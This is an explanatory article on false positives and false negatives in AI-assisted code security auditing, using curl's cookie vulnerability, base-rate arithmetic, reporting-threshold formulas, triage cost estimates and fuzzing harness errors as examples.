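# False Positives and False Negatives in AI-Assisted Security Auditing: Costs, Tuning and Evaluation

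## What are false positives and false negatives in a security audit?

A security audit searches a program's code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to cause harm the software should prevent. Security researchers have long audited code by reading it and running automatic checkers. Many now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually as agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on such systems, describes an agent as a model that works in a loop. It takes in the current state of the task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a program, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. An agent hunting for vulnerabilities may read a whole code repository, trace how data flows through it, run a trial attack and explain how an attacker would exploit a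 flaw.

A false positive is a reported flaw that is not a vulnerability. A false negative is a vulnerability in the audited code that the audit did not report. Both errors long predate AI, but people now have far more claims to sort. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to searches with AI.

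### One finding, from candidate to advisory

A finding is a claim, by a tool or a person, that a particular piece of code has a security flaw. It is only a candidate until somebody checks it. A case from curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over networks, shows how a finding goes from candidate to public warning.

In August 2025 Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for vulnerabilities, found a flaw in how curl handles cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores with its visitors. If a site marks a cookie as secure, an unencrypted connection to the same site should not be able to overwrite it. According to curl's advisory, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), when the unencrypted site tried to set a cookie with the same name and a bare slash as its path, curl's comparison code read past the single byte of memory that held the path. The program could then crash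 or wrongly let the unencrypted site replace the secure cookie.

The tool's part ended there, and the reporter, whoever passes a finding to the people responsible for the code, acted next. In this case the credit went to Google Big Sleep, and the report reached curl on 11 August. The next step was triage, which means deciding whether a finding is real, how severe it is and what to do about it. Large companies often employ separate triagers, but at curl the maintainers, the people who look after the code, do the job themselves. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes their process. Seven experienced maintainers formed the security team. One of them usually answered a new report within the hour, and several then spent hours or days questioning the reporter and running any test code that came with the claim. They dismissed most reports quickly. Some reports described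 a real bug with no security consequence, and the team moved those to the public bug tracker. Only a small fraction proved to be vulnerabilities.

To guide these decisions, curl's vulnerability disclosure policy lists kinds of problems that the project does not count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, faults that appear only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way, and most cases where a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse.

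The cookie finding passed, and the team rated it Low, the lowest of curl's four severity levels. An attacker would need to control the unencrypted site or sit between it and the user, and could not choose what was in the memory that curl wrongly read. Severity is a judgement, and others rated the flaw higher. OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), its record in a public database, lists a score of 7.5 out of 10, or High, on a numerical scale that curl's maintainers refuse to use.

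Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the fix. At the time, the team added fixes for flaws rated Low or Medium to the public code without mentioning security, so that the fixes got some testing before the release. The team also writes an advisory, ideally with the reporter, which explains the mistake and lists the affected versions. Each advisory has a CVE identifier, a unique code for one specific vulnerability. The CVE Program lets more than 400 partner organisations, including curl, assign these codes, so a CVE identifier on a curl flaw means that curl's own maintainers accepted the claim. The maintainers warned the distributors who package curl for operating systems on 5 September, and published the fixed version and the advisory on 10 September, thirty days after the report.

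At that time a reporter could also claim a bug bounty, a payment from a software maker or sponsor to outsiders who report valid vulnerabilities. The curl project has since stopped paying for reports and now asks people to file Low and Medium findings publicly from the start.

Publishing a new version protects no one until distributors and users install it, as the security consultancy SRLabs stresses in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* (2026). SRLabs also reports that, in its own audits, AI produces useful leads, but nearly all of them still need an expert to judge whether an attacker can reach the flaw and what harm would follow.

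### The four outcomes and how to count them

Suppose a tool examines a set of items, such as every function (a named block of code that does one job) in a program. Each item is either vulnerable or harmless, and the tool either reports it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Item is vulnerable | Item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool reports it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
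| **Tool does not report it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four ratios follow from the counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported findings that are real;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the vulnerabilities present that the tool reports;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags;
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (all items), the share of items that are vulnerable before any tool runs.

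People often say "false positive rate" when they mean the share of reports that are wrong, which is one minus precision. That share divides the false alarms by the number of reports, whereas the false positive rate divides them by the number of harmless items, so the two can differ enormously. The false positive rate also depends on what the auditor counts as an item. A program has far more lines than functions, so the same hundred false alarms yield a much lower rate per line than per function. Precision does not have this problem because its formula does not include true negatives, but it does depend on how people group several reports of one flaw.

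All four ratios assume that someone has decided which findings are real, but "real" can mean that the defect exists, that it matters for security, that the project does not already know about it, or that the maintainers will fix it. A finding can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so the same batch of reports can have a different precision under each. This is one reason why tool makers and maintainers quote different figures for the same work.

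### Why a low false positive rate can still mean mostly false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are vulnerable, a base rate of 0.1%. A tool with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 9 of the 10 vulnerable functions and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 509 reports would be real, so its precision would be under 2%. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms and precision would rise to about 47%.

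The arithmetic is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning the probability of an alarm given a flaw into the probability of a flaw given an alarm. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Vulnerable functions in 10,000 | Recall | False positive rate | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
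|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 | about 500 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, but a fiftyfold cut in the false positive rate improves it greatly. Precision also rises greatly when the same tool is used on code where one function in ten is vulnerable, as the last row shows. A tool that looks precise on a test set with many flaws can therefore overwhelm its users with false alarms when they run the same tool on mature software.

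Computer security researchers first applied the argument to intrusion detection, which means monitoring a running system's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how common the disease is (the base rate), a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

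Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At the same false positive rate but with 70% recall, 58% would be genuine. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be genuine even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would have stopped caring about alarms by then. This was a conjecture, as Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate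 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that researchers still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

Making a given detector stricter or laxer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson noted that a detector that flags everything misses nothing but has a false positive rate of 100%, while one that flags nothing has no false positives but misses every intrusion. Only a better detector can reduce both errors at once.

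The calculation applies to code with some caution, because nobody knows the base rate of vulnerabilities in a real program. An agent that searches a repository may also give no verdict on most functions, so its strict false positive rate can be hard to measure. Precision is easier to measure because it requires only the reports and someone to check them.

### Why one error is easier to see than the other

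Checking a tool's reports reveals its false positives but not its false negatives. In the first version of the example, a team that checks all 509 or so reports will find every false positive. To find the one vulnerable function that the tool missed, the team would also have to check the other 9,491 or so functions, without knowing where to look or whether anything was left to find. If they don't, the false negative will stay hidden until someone else finds the flaw.

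People who check findings also make mistakes. A triager who wrongly rejects a true finding turns it into a miss, and maintainers sometimes change harmless code to stop the reports. SRLabs cites a change in OpenSC, a smart card library, that an outside developer interpreted as a way to quiet automated scanners. These mistakes at least leave a report behind, while there is no comparable record of flaws that nobody reported. The curl project, for example, publishes every report it has handled, valid or not, so outsiders can count them.

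According to curl's machine-readable record, the cookie flaw was present in version 8.15.0 and in earlier releases. Anyone who audited one of those releases without reporting it had missed a vulnerability, which is a false negative. No one could have counted that miss before Big Sleep reported the flaw.

Many flaws go undetected for much longer. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl vulnerabilities were about eight years old on average when reported, and that the median had recently fallen from seven years to about six. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, though its method probably overstates the delay. These figures exclude flaws that nobody has found.

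Heavy testing can also miss vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that its AI model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had executed five million times without detecting the problem. AI auditors miss vulnerabilities too. Paganini (2026) reported in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that a Mythos scan of curl yielded one CVE, and that weeks later the project fixed 18 more vulnerabilities found by others, one of them 25 years old.

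Recall on real software is therefore always provisional. In *A curl mountain movie* (2026), Stenberg counted the known vulnerabilities in each past version of curl. Version 7.34.0, from 2013, had the most, with 101 of the 206 that the project had published by June 2026. If an audit of that version, done when it was new, had reported ten of those flaws and no false ones, its precision would have been 100% and would still be 100% today. Its recall would have looked excellent until people found the other 91 flaws. It would now be just under 10%, and each further flaw found in that version would lower it again. Evaluators can estimate misses sooner, for example by testing a tool on code whose flaws they already know, but for a program in daily use the full count of false negatives is never available on the day the audit ends.

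## What does each error cost, and when is a finding worth reporting?

Someone has to decide which findings to report long before anyone knows what the audit missed. That decision depends on how likely a finding is to be real and how much harm each kind of error would do.

### What a false positive costs

Rejecting a false claim takes time. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws with AI, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) note that a maintainer who receives a plausible report may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code paths, work out whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions and build settings the claim covers, and try to reproduce the fault. Stenberg reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that the better reports curl receives take longer to assess. A convincing false positive therefore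 tends to take longer to reject than a crude one, which an experienced reader can dismiss in minutes.

False reports delay the real ones. If a team can check six reports a week and receives ten, nine of them false, its backlog grows by four a week. After ten weeks, 40 reports are waiting, and a real one that arrives then will wait almost seven weeks if the team checks them in order. If the senders had held back half of the false reports, five or six would arrive each week and the team could roughly keep up.

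False positives also reduce developers' trust in a tool. According to Google's book on software engineering, published on its Abseil site, developers often want to use a static analyzer (a tool that examines code without running it) only if few of its warnings are false. A correct warning can also reduce trust, because users who misunderstand it will treat it as a false alarm.

Finally, people may change code that didn't need fixing. The OpenSC change that SRLabs described was small, but an automated system could make thousands like it. In tests for Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, three AI models voted on which of a scanner's findings were real, and the company's engineers judged that half of the findings that passed the vote were false. If the company had let an AI apply fixes for every finding that passed, half the fixes would have been unnecessary. Each unnecessary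 change has to be reviewed, and it can break a feature or even introduce a vulnerability.

### What a false negative costs

The main cost of a miss is the expected loss from exploitation, which is the chance that an attacker uses the flaw before anyone fixes it, multiplied by the damage. That chance is usually small. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck figures showing that, by the end of 2025, only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year were known to have been exploited. Most misses therefore cost nothing, but a few are ruinous. If a flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million loss, the expected cost of missing it is $20,000, although the actual loss will be either nothing or $2 million.

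VulnCheck counted 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE record was published. For these flaws, even a prompt response to the public warning would have been too late, and only earlier discovery could have helped.

A miss can also turn a routine repair into an emergency. The curl team had thirty days to prepare its cookie fix, test it and warn distributors. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, maintainers have to drop other work, and users have to install a hurried patch that cannot recover data already stolen.

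False assurance is a subtler harm. After an audit that finds nothing, a company may release the software sooner, connect it to the internet or cancel a second audit. If the result was weak evidence, this is worse than having no audit. When Contrast Security ran a simple AI scan three times on the same 50,000 lines of code, only 6 of about 35 distinct findings appeared in all three runs. Many of the others may have been false, but a flaw's absence from one run of such a scanner is weak evidence that the code doesn't contain it.

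### Who pays

The person who sends a report usually bears little of the cost of either error.

| Cost | Which error causes it | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | False positive | Maintainers or a company's security staff, unless the reporter checks first |
| Delay to real reports | False positive | Users, who stay exposed for longer |
| Lost trust | False positive | Honest reporters, whose later findings get less attention, and users |
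| Needless or harmful changes | False positive | Maintainers who review them and users whose software breaks |
| Exploitation | False negative | Users and the organisations that run the software |
| Emergency repair | False negative | Maintainers and system administrators |
| False assurance | False negative | Anyone who relied on the audit |

AI has made the imbalance much larger. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but wrong report in seconds, while experts spend hours or even days reviewing it. Companies can budget for those hours, but Pesoli and colleagues note that in open-source projects they often come out of volunteers' nights and weekends. Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for plausible AI-written reports with no real content. A Linux Foundation survey found that slop affects large projects most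 and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern, as Zorz reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

Pesoli and colleagues want the organisation that runs the search to do more of the work that follows. It would validate each finding and prepare a test and a candidate fix before contacting the maintainers, leaving them less to do. GitHub and Microsoft tried something close to this with six open-source projects. As Wolf and Cochran described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), the pilot began with thousands of AI-generated candidates, but the maintainers received only 99 private reports, all of which the senders had already checked.

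### The reporting threshold

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect what an auditor should report. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is real and *B* the benefit of reporting it if it is. Checking costs *V* whether the finding is real or not. If it turns out to be a false alarm, there is extra harm *F*, such as lost trust or the risk of a bad code change. Compared with staying silent, the expected value of reporting is

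*pB* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

and the finding is worth reporting when this is greater than zero. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the condition becomes

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*)

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold. The auditor should pass a finding to a person only if the probability that it is real is at least this high. OpenAI has described a rule of the same form for its code reviewer.

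In this illustration, checking a finding costs $300, and a false alarm causes another $200 of harm. Real figures vary enormously between projects.

| Benefit if real | Reporting threshold | Expected value of a finding with a 10% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5% | gain of $1,520 |
| $1,000 | 42% | loss of $380 |
| $300 | 100% | loss of $450 |

A finding that is probably false can still be worth reporting if the flaw would be serious. A one-in-ten chance of a security hole in a widely used server justifies a few hours of checking, but the same chance of a minor flaw does not. If fixing a flaw is worth no more than the time it takes to check the finding, reporting it gains nothing, even when the finding is certain to be true.

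A threshold of 2.5% applies to the least likely finding that is still worth sending. All the others have a better chance of being real, so we can expect fewer than 97.5% of the reports to be false. The decision has to be made for each finding, so the formula should use that finding's probability of being real rather than the tool's overall precision. A tool whose reports are right half the time may produce some findings that are almost certain and others with a 1% chance.

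Under the same formula, an auditor who makes findings easier to check can report less certain ones. Suppose a finding comes with a clear explanation and a quick way to test it, so that checking costs $50 instead of $300. The threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.2% for the serious flaw and from 42% to 21% for the minor one.

### Why attackers can tolerate more mistakes

Attackers also get false positives, since a model searching for exploitable flaws will suggest many that don't exist, but they can usually discard them with less effort than defenders can. Lang (2026), of the security firm ObjectSecurity, argues that an attacker can explore a thousand ideas, drop the ones that fail and keep searching. A defender has to evaluate every credible finding and then fix it, reduce its effects or knowingly accept the risk.

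Pesoli and colleagues report that a thousand runs in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, or under $20 each on average, and yielded several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding it should include the failed runs. If an attacker could test each idea automatically for $20, with no extra harm from a false alarm and a $20,000 gain from success, the threshold would be 0.1%, compared with 2.5% for the defender in the earlier example, where the flaw was worth just as much.

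Misses are also less of a problem for the attacker, so a tool that is far too weak for defence could still be good enough for attack. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the chance of finding each is independent of the others. An attacker whose tool has a 10% chance of finding each one will find at least one 65% of the time. A defender whose tool has a 90% chance of finding each one will still miss at least one 65% of the time.

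In practice the gap is narrower. A flaw in the code is often not enough to break in, because other defences block the attack. Pesoli and colleagues describe several hundred attempts by an Anthropic model to write working exploits for Firefox. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test environment with some security features removed. Attackers also risk detection when they try an exploit on a live system, and many prefer to steal a password.

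Valsorda, who formerly led the security team for the Go programming language, thinks attackers probably have the same triage bottleneck as defenders, because they too must work out which of a model's findings are real (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, 2026). This is plausible for flaws that are hard to test without access to the target, but much less so for flaws in free software, which attackers can test on their own machines as often as they like.

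Live contests show that being able to tolerate more errors does not guarantee a win. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on competitions in which AI agents attacked rivals' systems while keeping their own running, and found near-parity between attack and defence once defenders had to meet those practical constraints. The contests had short time limits and small systems, so they don't settle which side has the advantage outside them.

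### A $315 scan and a $128,000 queue

Contrast Security's best-known figures come from a scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The company used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose AI model, with fairly basic instructions. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. The company assumed that an engineer costs $72 an hour and needs half an hour to check each finding.

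At $36 per half-hour check, checking all 3,560 findings would cost $128,160, about 400 times the scanning fee. It would take one person 1,780 hours, or most of a working year. But nobody spent this money, and the half-hour is an assumption. The company concedes that many of the findings would not deserve a check. Checking only the 1,000 findings with high ratings would cost $36,000, though Contrast Security also found the ratings unreliable.

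The company stands to gain from a discouraging result. It sells runtime security, which monitors applications while they run, and its article recommends such monitoring as the way to filter out the noise from AI scanners.

A scan with a large triage bill can still be worthwhile, depending on how many of the findings were real and what they were worth. Contrast Security called the vast majority noise but gave no precision figure for this scan. If each finding cost $36 to check, each false alarm did the same $200 of extra harm, and each real flaw found were worth $20,000, the scan would break even if about 1.2% of the findings were real, or 42 out of 3,560. If each real flaw were worth only $1,000, about 700 would have to be real.

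A better scan can shift spending from human triage to scanning fees. Contrast Security also tried a system of agents that each looked for one type of flaw. The company stopped before covering the whole application, but estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. On that estimate, the more careful scan would cost about as much as the simple one and leave the engineers with far less to read.

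On a 50,000-line program, the scan by specialised agents would have the lowest total cost once the checking of findings is included. It cost $50 to run and returned 8 findings. The simple scan cost $3 and returned 36, while Anthropic's commercial scanner, Claude Security, cost $236 and returned 19. At $36 to check each finding, the totals would be about $340 for the specialised agents, $920 for Claude Security and $1,300 for the simple scan. The simple scan was also the only one of the three to miss the two clearest real flaws.

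Another figure from that comparison deserves less weight because the counts behind it are inconsistent. Contrast Security reports that all three scanners agreed on only three of 59 distinct findings, or 5%. Those three findings would account for nine reports and the other 56 for at least one each, making at least 65, but the scanners returned only 63. The company may have mixed counts from different runs.

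Pesoli and colleagues account for these costs more generally. They divide the cost of a campaign into candidate generation, validation, proof of impact, preparation of fixes, and the maintainers' triage and release work. The cost of a validated finding is the cost of generating and checking all the candidates, divided by the number that prove real. For the $315 scan, that would be about $360 per real finding if 10% were real and about $3,600 if 1% were. Cheaper models reduce the cost of generating candidates, which was already the smallest item.

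The paper applies the method to Firefox. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the browser's maker, 112 reports from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. That puts the total checking cost at $5,600 to $56,000, or roughly $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. The tenfold range comes entirely from the assumptions, since nobody published the hours the work took. Under the same assumptions, checking all 3,560 of Contrast Security's findings would cost $178,000 to $1.8 million.

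### When there is not enough time to check everything

The formula so far treats each finding separately and assumes the team can always pay for another hour of expert time, which most teams can't. When more findings arrive than the reviewers can handle, checking one means leaving another unread, so a finding that passes the basic threshold may still not be worth adding to the queue.

Reviewers should then rank findings by net expected value per hour. In the following example, an hour costs $100 and a false alarm still causes $200 of extra harm.

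| Finding | Chance of being real | Benefit if real | Hours to check | Net expected value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely minor flaw | 90% | $1,000 | 0.5 | $830 | $1,660 |
| Possible serious flaw | 10% | $20,000 | 3 | $1,520 | $507 |
| Unlikely serious flaw | 5% | $20,000 | 3 | $510 | $170 |

All three are worth checking if there is time. With only three and a half hours, the team should check the first two and gain $2,350 on average. If the unlikely flaw arrived first and the team worked in order of arrival, it would have time for only that one and the minor flaw, and would gain $1,340.

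The same reasoning raises the reporting threshold. If a finding takes *h* hours to check, and each of those hours could have gone to other findings with a net value of *c*, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*V* + *ch* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*)

When other work worth $500 an hour is waiting, the threshold for a serious flaw that takes three hours to check rises from 2.5% to 9.9%. The minor flaw with a $1,000 benefit would no longer be worth a three-hour check even if it were certainly real. It stays at the top of the table only because it takes half an hour to check. The right threshold therefore changes with the length of the queue, and a tool that suits a company with twenty security engineers may report far too many findings for a project with one maintainer.

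Engineers' time remains a limit even when precision improves. As Lang notes, ten thousand real findings still need the same engineers to write, test and release the fixes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue, which each one leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. In one example, vulnerabilities arrive at a rate of five per unit of time and defenders have the resources to patch 2.5. If AI makes both discovery and attack four times faster while the defenders' resources stay the same, the number of successful exploits rises disproportionately. The example is hypothetical, but it explains why Pesoli and colleagues want to judge AI auditing by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour instead of by the number of flaws it finds.

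### How false positives lead to false negatives

Finding a flaw protects no one unless someone acts on the report. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and a tool with 90% recall reports 90 of them, but with so many false alarms that reviewers act on only half of the real findings. The effective recall is then 45%. A more selective tool with 70% recall reports only 70, but if reviewers act on 90% of those, 63 get fixed. The first tool would get more vulnerabilities fixed only if reviewers acted on more than 70% of its real findings.

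*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier studies in which operators learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and then acted on it at about the same rate. If reviewers responded to findings in the same way, effective recall would be recall multiplied by precision. The 45% and 63% in the example would then correspond to tools with precisions of 50% and 90%.

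In the experiment, 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, judged whether simulated login alerts were real. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and the median precision of the alerts they escalated was 33%, compared with 80% in the first group. But the two groups caught similar shares of the real attacks, with medians of 86% and 83%. On average, the second group caught fewer, as expected (69% compared with 78%), but the difference was too small to be statistically significant with this many participants.

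So false alarms wasted the volunteers' effort without clearly making them miss more attacks. One participant said they escalated many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. The greater danger is that a maintainer who has read false reports for a year may stop opening them. The experiment could not test this because it lasted under an hour and participants had to answer every alert. The halved attention in the example is therefore an assumption about long-term behavior that the experiment neither confirms nor refutes.

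There is better evidence that false alarms also cause misses when people add exceptions to silence them and then leave those exceptions in place. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them only 304 times. The researchers estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Many of these were no doubt sensible, and log monitoring differs from code auditing. But developers can silence code scanners in much the same way, and an exception that suits today's code may hide a real flaw after the code changes.

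### Where the simple model fails

*B* is the hardest number to estimate. The curl maintainers rated their cookie flaw Low, while a public database scored it High. If one reader values a flaw like this at $1,000 and another at $20,000, their thresholds will be 42% and 2.5%, so they can disagree about whether to report a finding even if they agree on how likely it is to be real. Averages are also unreliable when a few disasters account for most of the loss. If the chance of a $2 million loss is 0.1% instead of 1%, *B* falls from $20,000 to $2,000, and nobody has enough data on a single flaw to tell those two probabilities apart.

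*B* also depends on what would have happened without the report. Valsorda argues that reports from outsiders have lost much of their special value because maintainers can now run the same models and get similar results. That would lower *B*. But attackers can run those models too, which raises *B* because an unfixed flaw is more likely to do harm. *B* is greatest when an attacker would have looked for the flaw but the maintainers would not.

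The formula ignores the fact that findings are often related. If five people run similar tools on the same project and report the same flaw, the first report may be worth $20,000 and the other four almost nothing, but a maintainer still has to read each duplicate closely enough to recognise it. A reporter should therefore multiply the benefit by the probability that the report is new.

False alarms can share a cause too. Contrast Security's simple scan labelled a database query critical because the code inserted text into a command, a common route for attacks, but the text was a constant that no user could change. If a scanner made the same mistake about forty similar queries, one careful check might dismiss them all, and multiplying the time for a full check by forty would greatly overstate the work. Related flaws can also matter more together than apart, as when an attacker needs one to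 get into a program and another to escape its restrictions. For these reasons, it makes sense to group related findings before deciding which to report.

The largest problem is that the formula adds up everyone's costs and benefits, while the reporter bears only some of them. Suppose a reporter can generate and submit a finding for $1 and would earn a $500 bounty if it is real. Submitting is then worthwhile for the reporter whenever the finding has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. If fixing the flaw would be worth $1,000, the threshold for everyone together is 42%, using the earlier checking costs. Reports between those two thresholds benefit the reporter on average but produce an expected loss overall. Volunteer maintainers have the opposite problem, since they do the checking while most of the benefit goes to users. If they considered only their own costs and benefits, they would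 have little reason to read any report.

Bug bounty platforms, which handle reports on behalf of software makers, have tried to close this gap by making reports harder to submit. Some require a working demonstration or a refundable deposit, and others limit how many reports a newcomer can send. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how such rules affect the software maker. In it, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The rules make taking part harder for the researchers but not for the attackers, who never submit anything. In the main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. The software maker has fewer reports to check, but attackers find more of the flaws first.

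The software maker gains only if reports are costly enough to process. Otherwise, the added damage from attacks exceeds the savings, and the loss grows with the cost of a successful attack. When the model assigned no cost to triage, the rules raised the company's costs by 1.2 units if a successful attack cost 30, and by 11 units if it cost 100. These figures don't include harm to users.

These results probably make the rules look worse than they are. The model contains no worthless reports, which are the main thing the rules are supposed to prevent. Oyama and colleagues also chose their numbers to match an earlier model, and with a lower and arguably more realistic gain for attackers, the rules can help in cases where they hurt under the original numbers. Even so, a rule that deters good researchers along with careless ones saves checking time but leads to more missed vulnerabilities. A filter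 that removed only the worthless reports would be better, if it could be built.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a cautious test of whether such a rule has paid for itself, which assumes that attackers will find every severe flaw that researchers no longer report. If the rule saves a company $50,000 in triage and bounties but the company receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws, it can be certain that the rule has paid for itself only if a successful attack would cost less than $25,000. Waiting to see whether attacks increase is much slower. In the model's main example, the company would need to observe about 13 reports to detect the fall in valid reports, but about 112 breaches to detect the rise in breaches.

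## How do fuzzers, static analyzers and AI agents differ in what they miss and wrongly flag?

Most of a method's typical errors result from what it treats as evidence of a flaw. A fuzzer reports faults that occur while the program runs. A static analyzer reports code that might cause a fault in some run. An AI agent reports mismatches between what the code does and what it seems meant to do.

### Fuzzing

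A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also record which code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter those to make the next batch. Testers usually add a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. Without these checks, a read past the end of a buffer may have no visible effect.

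A crash is strong evidence that something went wrong, so fuzzers raise few false alarms about whether a defect exists. But a crash doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the defect. Many crashes come from bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, and these count as false positives if the audit covers only vulnerabilities.

Fuzzers miss flaws in code they never reach. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zlib, a widely used compression library. A test program called zlib's compression function but never the separate function that attaches an optional file header, so no input could reach the code that handles the header, however long the fuzzer ran.

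A fuzzer may also miss a flaw in code it reaches, because the fault may occur only when several values line up. Testing tools executed the FFmpeg line five million times without exposing its flaw. Other flaws cause no detectable fault. A sanitizer could have caught curl's cookie flaw because the code read past the end of a piece of memory. If the code had wrongly let the unencrypted site replace the cookie without misusing memory, a fuzzer would not have flagged the run. Testers can write extra checks for such cases, but only for rules they have thought of.

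### When the test program is at fault

A code library runs only when another program calls it, so to fuzz one, someone has to write a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls to the library. If the harness breaks the library's rules for how to call it, the library may crash even though it has no flaw.

Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for libaom, a video library, that used the fuzzer's input to choose between two image formats, I420 and I444, but always allocated only enough memory for I420. I420 stores a quarter as many colour values as I444, so when the harness chose I444, the library read past the end of the colour data. The sanitizer reported a memory error several calls deep inside libaom, so the harness's mistake looked like a bug in the library.

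PromeFuzz, an earlier tool that uses a language model to write harnesses and judge crashes, wrongly classified this crash as a library bug. Its model had the list of calls that led to the crash and a summary of the encoding function's rules, all of which the harness had followed. The harness broke a rule in the definition of the image formats, which the summary did not cover. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, PromeFuzz's precision was 0.32%, or about one real bug in 300 reports.

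Other AI harness generators have done better, though their results vary widely. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) presents HarnessAgent, whose false crashes often came from calling a library's internal functions before the library was ready. *MASFuzzer* (2026) and *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) report results for two more systems. The researchers who built each system judged its crashes.

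| System | Crashes or candidates judged | Real library bugs | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAgent | 58 | 15 | 26% |
| MASFuzzer | 43 | 16 | 37% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 80% |
| Java harness generator | 14 | 14 | 100% |

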